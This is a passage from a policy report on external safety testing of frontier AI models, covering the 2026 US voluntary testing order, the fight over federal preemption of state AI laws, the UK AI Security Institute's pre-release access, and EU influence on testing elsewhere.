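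| Does anyone outside the company test the model? | Not necessarily | Yes, the government | Yes, if the developer agrees |

Biden's 2023 order was compulsory, but it left testing to the developer. Because the 2026 order lets an outsider run the model, a developer that volunteers will undergo more external evaluation than Biden's order required. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example of adequate testing time, but the 2026 order sets it as a maximum, and the benchmark covers only one of the Code's four risks.

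Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the order as imposing no formal obligations but recognising that the government may need some role in the release of powerful models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions bills that would require some evaluations, so developers still had some reason to expect a federal duty.

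### How developers responded

The clearest response came before the order was issued, when industry figures lobbied against a tougher draft. Twelve days after the planned signing, they had a voluntary scheme with a review period a third as long as the draft's. This fits Thomas Lyon's warning that an industry will fight a compulsory measure harder if it expects the government to offer a gentler programme later. But the accounts of the lobbying calls are second-hand, and Trump himself disliked regulation, so the lobbying may have had less influence than it appears.

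The May testing agreements could be another response to the threat. CAISI announced them one day after the reports of a compulsory review, and Google, Microsoft and xAI may have signed to avoid that more burdensome option, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. Negotiating access to unreleased models takes longer than a day, so the companies can't have been reacting to the news reports alone, but their lobbyists may have known about the draft for weeks. Alternatively, the companies may simply have finished negotiating partnerships that the administration had promised the previous July.

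It is much harder to tell what developers did after June 2. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House declared the framework complete on August 3 but did not release the document, the planned tests or a starting date. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. The public had no reliable way to tell whether a developer gave the government 30 days with its newest model that summer or no time at all.

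The government has resumed asking for some reporting, though it no longer requires it. That autumn, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives CAISI's newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopted after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

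The administration has also set dates for outside checks under the White House Accord. Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors would be in place a year before Illinois requires an annual audit, so a company that meets the December date may be fulfilling its commitment under the accord, preparing for the Illinois requirement, or both.

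## How developers prepare when federal law may override state law

Congress or a court could override the Illinois audit requirement before 2028, so the audit may never start. The disclosure duties in California and New York could be overridden too. Federal politicians have been trying to displace state AI laws since 2025, but California's SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state rules without replacing them. The main bill of 2026 would instead replace them with federal duties, some of them stricter.

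### Three ways to displace a state law

An act of Congress is the surest way to override state law, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, whose prices, routes and services Congress expressly barred the states from regulating.

The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law. It has to win on the merits, one law at a time, and developers must normally keep complying until a court orders the state to stop enforcing the law.

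The federal government can also withhold money from states whose laws it opposes, but a developer's legal duties stay the same unless the state repeals the law.

### From a moratorium to a task force

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Despite that margin, supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

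In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

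The task force began work in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that it planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations, or were otherwise illegal. The argument about conflict with federal regulations looks weak against the frontier laws, since no binding federal rule covered catastrophic risk from AI models.

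States kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following summer.

### The Justice Department's case in Colorado

The Justice Department joined one lawsuit against a state AI law, but not a law aimed at frontier AI. In April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's SB24-205, which requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department intervened two weeks later. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity.

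That argument would not work against SB 53, which has no such provisions. xAI's own arguments could apply more easily. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* explains that the company also claimed Colorado was compelling speech through its disclosure demands and regulating conduct outside its borders. A developer could make both claims against a California law that requires it to publish a safety framework.

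It is less certain that the department has left the frontier laws alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (November 29, 2026) includes a chronology of the preemption fight that lists no suit against them, but the chronology also omits the Colorado case.

### Congress offers a replacement

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI.

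In return, the draft would have made developers with annual revenue above $500 million hire licensed auditors every six months. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations would be more agile than a federal regulator and could match the laboratories' capacity for innovation. The audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

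The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 divided people who wanted federal safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI refused to treat it even as a basis for discussion.

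The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. On July 23 they introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would preempt fewer state laws than the draft, but the preemption would be permanent.

| | June draft | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those aimed at the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Only those weaker than the federal rules |
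| Duration | Three years | No limit | Unknown |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Also audits of AI systems that help to build new models, reportedly |
| Text | Discussion draft | Introduced bill | Summary only |

Some later reporting mixes up the versions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator objected to the frontier bill's three-year preemption, but the three-year limit was in the June draft.

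### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill would create two outside checks. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to see whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The largest developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough.

The verification organisation would assess the framework, the developer's governance, its monitoring of risks, and its response to the risks it finds. The assessment would cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer would have to provide timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the organisation would have to describe any material limits on that access in its report.

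The organisation would report to Commerce and the developer at least every six months. The process after each report would run as follows:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends Commerce that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

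If the organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

The bill doesn't explicitly require the organisation to test models, but it gives the organisation a strong reason to. If a model the organisation has verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, Commerce must revoke its licence, unless the organisation had identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections and been ignored. An organisation that only read documents would put its business at considerable risk. It would be largely immune from lawsuits, so it would have less to fear from the victims of a bad assessment than from the regulator.

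For ordinary external evaluation, the main duty would still be disclosure. Every frontier developer would have to report how far a third party took part in assessing each new or substantially modified model, whereas SB 53 requires this only of large developers. But the bill also directs Commerce to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover, among other subjects, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Commerce could perhaps use that power to require outside testing, though a developer would probably argue that the power covers only what a framework must describe.

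### What section 9(b) would displace

Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House text, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas the bill covers: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

California could argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53's obligations, because SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when the sponsors introduced the bill. But the word "enforce" suggests that the clause also covers existing laws, and the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53 as a target. A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 on the day the bill passed would probably be right about the law, but it would be taking a risk until a court agreed.

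The clause would also block the compulsory testing that California's experts recommended in November, because the clause expressly covers requirements to give outsiders access to a model. California's laws on AI auditors might survive because they impose obligations on auditors, not developers. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack might also survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

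Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised the further objection that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for verification would take years to set up.

If the July version became law on July 1, 2027, states would lose the power to enforce their rules that day, and Commerce's licensing rules would be due in late December. The Illinois audit would have begun on January 1, 2028, but federal law would give developers until July 1, 2028 to hire an auditor. If Commerce licensed the first verification organisation that summer, the largest developers would have until the summer of 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until early 2030.

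For a developer that had prepared for Illinois, this would delay the audit by about six months and then impose stricter rules. The public would lose more, because for up to a year neither federal law nor the laws of these states would require a safety framework. Reports on new models would continue, since the bill sets no later start date for them.

Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, as saying that the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence.

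### A floor instead of a ceiling

When Trahan introduced the bill in July, she said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On November 19 she released a summary of a different approach, floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in place. At the end of November, the July version was still the latest full text of the bill.

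Deadlines for reporting serious incidents show the difference. California allows 15 days, its experts have proposed 48 hours, and the July bill would normally allow 72 hours. As introduced, the federal bill would displace the 15-day deadline and prevent California from adopting the 48-hour one. A 72-hour federal floor would also displace the 15-day deadline but would let California adopt the 48-hour one.

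Comparing whole laws would be harder, because a state might require a more thorough audit than the federal government but of fewer companies. Without the text, nobody can tell whether a court would compare such laws clause by clause or as a whole, or who would decide before a case reached court.

The change would make planning easier in one respect. Under a ceiling, Congress may make some of a developer's preparation for a strict state law unnecessary. Under a floor, the strictest state law is likely to survive, so preparing for it is fairly safe. But developers would lose the single standard that made the bill attractive to them. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

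### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

These majorities make a federal ceiling less likely, but Democrats could still fail to pass a federal floor. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump wants a light national standard, and the Republicans most interested in a federal bill may have little reason to support one that leaves the toughest state laws in place.

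Democrats also have competing plans. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, rejects a federal ceiling on state AI rules and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Others want to pause advanced AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

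Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The rewrite makes that timetable look optimistic, and any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, must start again in the new Congress. At the panel in early December, the Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

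A developer planning for 2027 should therefore probably assume that the state laws will apply. States may also add to these laws. Utah legislators, for example, are considering whether to require audits.

### What developers did meanwhile

External evaluation continued, and in some respects expanded, while the state laws were in doubt. The tests of GPT-5 became public a month after the Senate vote, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came within a few months of Trump's order. The pledges to embed evaluators came while the FRONTIER Act was in committee.

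These events rule out a general halt to outside testing, but they don't directly show how any developer planned for preemption. The state laws at risk, like the 2023 executive order, did not require outside testing of a model, so developers had little reason to cancel it.

Safety frameworks offer better evidence of how developers prepare, because SB 53 does require them. OpenAI intends its public framework to serve both SB 53 and the EU Code. A company might well write one document for several laws because it expects Congress to override state law, or only because it wants to reduce its legal work.

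OpenAI is also only one company, so a better test would compare the frameworks of all the large developers before and after Trump's order of December 2025, and again after the FRONTIER Act appeared. If the prospect of preemption influenced them, some should have removed promises that went beyond EU requirements.

Contracts with evaluators could reveal even more about how developers prepare if they allowed a developer to withdraw when a law changed. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo lasts four months. A company unsure of future law might prefer such a short commitment, but four months is also a natural length for a pilot. It is unclear whether these contracts mention legal changes.

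A developer that already complied with California's similar rules had little left to do for New York's law, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was preparing. If it published nothing new for New York in the autumn of 2026, it might have been counting on federal law to override New York's, or it might already have been ready to comply.

### Preparation that survives a change of law

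In the cost calculation for a single developer, a 30% chance of repeal made early preparation noticeably less attractive. That calculation assumed that no duty would remain after repeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state duty would end because a similar federal duty was coming, so much of the preparation would still be useful.

| Preparation | What it would serve | If Congress displaced the state laws |
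|---|---|---|
| Secure access for outside evaluators | EU Code, FRONTIER Act | Still useful |
| Records of who tested each model and what they found | EU Code, all three state laws, FRONTIER Act | Still useful |
| A published safety framework | All three state laws, FRONTIER Act | Useful after revision to meet Commerce's rules |
| An annual compliance audit | Illinois, FRONTIER Act | Useful if the auditor meets the federal conditions |
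| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | California, FRONTIER Act | Same work, sent to Commerce instead of California |
| Hiring an assessor designated under California's SB 813 | Voluntary in California | May not count, since the federal licence is separate |

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and a later version could change some entries. A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 would change more of them, because it would remove state duties without adding federal ones. Even then, evaluator access and testing records would still help developers follow the EU Code.

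eWeek makes a similar point about businesses that use AI, which it says would still need vendor documentation and risk reviews after preemption. The argument is probably stronger for frontier developers, whose federal duties would closely resemble the state ones. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, developers have reason to expect some form of audit whichever government imposes it.

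Uncertainty about preemption therefore gives developers little reason to delay building access for evaluators. They have more reason to delay hiring an auditor specifically for Illinois, because federal law might set different conditions for independence and a later deadline. That delay would be hard to detect, since signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The clearest sign would be a developer hiring an auditor for the Accord but leaving the Illinois requirements out of the contract.

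## Testing in the UK without the promised law

Developers can read the American state laws, although Congress may still override them. In Britain, the Labour government has promised since July 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models but has still not published a bill. During that time, the UK AI Security Institute continued to test new models before release, under agreements that any developer can end. The US government seems to have caused the institute's most serious loss of access, in September 2026.

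### A promise without a text

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour won the election that July. Many people expected a bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, but GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the government dropped it at the last minute. The speech said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

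Peter Kyle, the new government's technology secretary, was more specific about what the law would contain. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him saying that Labour would write the existing voluntary codes into law and make developers release their safety data. A requirement to release data is a disclosure duty, so even a developer that believed Kyle could not be sure the law would require outside testing.

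Lord Holmes, a peer who campaigns for AI legislation, writes in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that a draft bill was due at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026. The Guardian reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, after Vice-President JD Vance had attacked European regulation. The bill's scope also seemed to be narrowing. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government described it as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

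The latest King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). It offered only "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under controlled conditions. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and his government's AI update of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill either. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single statutory oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

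Ministers then sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12. He proposed using a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans put no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

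In November a House of Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Burnham told MPs on November 30 that humans must keep control of AI, and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027. In the meantime, he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A developer would therefore have thought a British law fairly likely in mid-2024, unlikely by spring 2026, and somewhat more likely by the end of that year.

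### What the institute can do if a developer refuses

The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and no statute defines its powers. The page on its website for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still places it in the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says that department no longer exists. Ministers can move or rename a body like this without a vote in Parliament.

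IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests* reports that the institute gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that withholds a model breaks no law. The institute cannot fine the developer, delay the release or demand a copy of the model. The Joint Committee found that British regulators also lack these powers before a release.

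The AI Security Institute can still wait and test a model once it is on sale, but by then customers can already use any dangerous ability it has. The institute also can't test a model this way if the developer doesn't sell it in Britain. Its first published results, which its *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024, came from tests of publicly available models and covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy.

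### The models it has tested

The table lists models that developers, officials or journalists have said the institute tested. The institute may have tested others without anyone saying so.

| Model | Date | What is known about the institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Autumn 2024 | Joint test with the US institute |
| o1 | December 2024 | Joint test with the US institute |
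| o3 | April 2025 | Tested before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos models | 2026 | Early access |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | OpenAI's system card lists vulnerabilities the institute found |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Tests under way; unclear whether they began before release |

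Access to Mythos was unusual. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get it early.

In December 2025 the institute published a report on two years of testing. It found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many subjects, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. If so, the testing benefits developers whether or not a law is coming, because skilled attackers examine their products before criminals do.

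### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

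Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is unclear how many tests the institute missed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

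On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* repeats a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a summit with King Charles, where ministers talked to technology executives. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

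### What a statute would add

The most obvious addition would be a power to compel access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of this power among ten gaps in British safeguards. It also notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. The government would therefore probably have to make access a condition of selling a model in Britain.

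That condition would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. It might have helped with ordinary commercial models later that month. A developer could have told the White House that British law required it to hand over the models, although it could also have delayed its British launch by a few weeks.

The time for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a week. Parliament could also set a minimum testing time by statute, but developers would then have to plan their British release dates around it.

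Publication is another weak point. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, says the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Some of their findings reach the public in system cards, which the developers write. If the institute had a legal right to publish, provided it removed dangerous details, it could give its own account of a test even if the developer disliked it.

Independence from ministers is harder to judge. Burnham helped openness by asking the institute to publish its November letter warning him about AI risks, but a prime minister who can ask for publication can presumably discourage it too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American testing centre from publishing its model assessments. A statute could make such interference unlawful in Britain. But Transformer also suggests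 that the British institute is influential partly because it is close to government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a fully separate body might lose that kind of connection.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become the regulator, while the Commons committee wants a separate regulator, with the institute supplying technical evidence. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee's proposed regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release.

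### Was the threat of a law needed?

British access to frontier models seems to have held up or grown until September 2026, even as the prospect of the bill receded. Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He had reason to present the arrangement favourably, but the named tests broadly support his claim. If developers had been cooperating mainly to avoid a British statute, access should have shrunk, so the threat of an imminent law was probably not necessary to keep testing going.

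The promise of a law may have helped to get testing started. The first pre-release tests in the table came within months of the July 2024 King's Speech. But the institute ran them jointly with its American counterpart, which had its own agreements with the developers, so the British promise is only one possible explanation.

The threat of a law also never quite disappeared. Narayan said in August 2026 that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. As in Segerson and Miceli's model, even a small chance of a law could make a modest burden acceptable to developers, and giving testers a week or two of access to a finished AI system may be modest enough.

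The institute's expertise is a more direct explanation. Mint reports that it has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the American centre, and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, has served as its interim director, so it has knowledge that a developer worried about state hackers can't easily buy elsewhere.

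EU law may also be part of the reason developers give the British institute access. The institute would probably count as a qualified outside evaluator under the Code for the risks it tests, so a developer could use a voluntary UK test to help meet its EU commitments. This would explain some of the access after August 2025, but it explains the 2024 tests less well, because the Code was still a draft then.

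None of these advantages protected the institute's access once the White House objected. Its staff were as skilled in September 2026 as they had been in the spring, and pressure in Parliament for a law was rising, but American policy had changed. The British government regained access by talking to Washington.

### Whether to legislate anyway

The committee's case for a law holds even if developers grant access, because under the present system nothing has to happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested but had no power to hold back the release of any of them. MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the voluntary approach did not provide adequate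 assurance and that new statutory powers should replace it.

The main reply is that compulsion could make developers less cooperative. De Zoete describes the institute as being in "daily conversation" with developers, which would be hard to require by law. A company facing a regulator might send every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the law specified. A paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, urged the government to make the testing institute an independent scientific body rather than a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, and their employers may well prefer a scientific body to a regulator, but its authors included academics with less at stake.

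A separate regulator would reduce this problem but not remove it, because developers might still be guarded with the institute if it sent its results straight to the enforcer. This may overstate how much some developers would mind. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessments. TechRadar adds that a rich company can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its smaller rivals, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that it would welcome whatever rules Parliament wrote.

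Britain also needs the American government's cooperation. If the Guardian was right, ministers delayed the bill partly to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. The delay did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026, which weakens the case for waiting. But Narayan might have found it harder to reverse that request within weeks if Britain had just imposed new duties on American companies.

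When Mythos appeared, the EU had a law and Britain did not, yet only the British institute got early access. This is only a limited test of whether compulsion works better, because the Commission could not demand access to any model until August 2026. The comparison will be fairer once the Commission has used that power and researchers can see whether developers give it as much access as they volunteer to the British institute.

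## Do EU expectations change testing outside Europe?

EU law has influenced at least one safety document that an American developer applies to its models wherever it releases them. It is much less clear whether EU law has changed who tests those models.

The Brussels effect, a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford, has two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules in other markets because one version of a product is cheaper than two. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own laws. Under the de facto form, Americans would get a model that outsiders had tested because its developer signed the Code. Under the de jure form, California, for example, could adopt the Code's definition of an independent evaluator.

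### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that EU rules spread when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, the companies' customers can't move away, and the product is hard to vary by region. External evaluation meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The EU has about 450 million people, a market few developers would want to give up. Nagrath (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act binds any provider whose models reach users there. She writes for a Washington think tank and objects to the costs for American companies, so the Act's critics also think it reaches American laboratories.

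The EU's AI Office gained strong powers in August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but it has few staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the office has about 145 employees, of whom only about 35 supervise the most powerful models, by one researcher's estimate. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers warn that the most demanding EU duties rely on developers' own declarations. The shortage of staff gives the AI Office good reason to want outside evaluators, but also makes it harder for the office to notice when a developer has used none.

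The Code is stricter on model testing than any American law in force, but it applies only to companies that signed it. The Act itself lets developers test with their own staff. If California adopted its experts' recommendation of independent testing throughout training, its rules would be stricter than the EU's, and EU rules would add little there.

The fourth condition is that companies can't avoid the rules by moving. The AI Act meets it because the Act covers developers serving European consumers, wherever those developers are based. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that demand should be fairly inelastic. If compliance made AI products much worse or more expensive, customers would buy fewer of them and companies might leave the EU. An outside test costs little compared with training a frontier model, and customers would mostly notice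 only a delay.

The strongest argument for a Brussels effect is that developers are likely to use the same model everywhere. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that training these models costs so much that developers are unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction. If so, a dangerous ability that an evaluator finds while testing for EU purposes is also present in the model Americans use. Retraining the model in response would benefit users everywhere, but developers could instead add a filter around the model for European users alone.

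### Releasing later in Europe, or not at all

The Code requires outside evaluation before a model goes on the EU market, even if the model is already on sale elsewhere. Suppose a developer launches a model in the United States on March 1 and in Europe on April 1, and outsiders test it for 20 business days in between. The developer would have complied with the Code, but Americans would have used the model for about a month before the tests were finished.

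Entrevue's *L'AI Act européen entre en application, entre ambitions et incertitudes* reports that companies have warned the Act may delay the release of some models in Europe by a few weeks, which is about as long as an external test takes. Companies that want lighter rules benefit from making this warning, so it is weak evidence of what they will do.

If a developer withholds a model from Europe entirely, it has little reason under the Code to invite outside testers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Dagens PS also reports that American export restrictions delayed a Mythos model because of concern about its cyber capabilities. EU rules may therefore have the least influence over the models that most need outside testing.

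A test carried out only for a European release would be hard to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic usually name the model that outsiders tested without mentioning a region, and the full report to the AI Office is confidential. The best sign would be an external evaluation that started after the American launch and finished before the European one, though its findings would still apply to the model Americans were using.

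### How the 2022 prediction has fared

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of it to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for products the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU AI market.

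It is too early to judge whether the EU's high-risk rules change testing outside Europe, because the EU has postponed them. Legal 500 explains that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

They were less certain about foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose models, but noted that legislators might add duties for these, as later happened. They also thought developers might make such models comply by default so that companies building on them could sell in Europe. This reasoning applies better to documentation than to external evaluation, because a business customer may need a model's technical details to meet its own duties but rarely needs to know whether an outsider tested it for cyberattacks.

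Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules. They thought the US federal government was unlikely to set stricter rules than the EU, and Congress has not passed a stricter law. They also raised the possibility of a "California effect", in which Californian rules influence federal ones. The FRONTIER Act bill would be an example for disclosure if it passed, because its disclosure provisions on third-party assessment are much like those in California's SB 53.

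The evidence that EU expectations spread beyond Europe is better for AI governance in general. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures are not legally required to follow it. But a company can cite a law without changing what it does, and this finding is not about external testing of frontier models.

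### Who signed the Code

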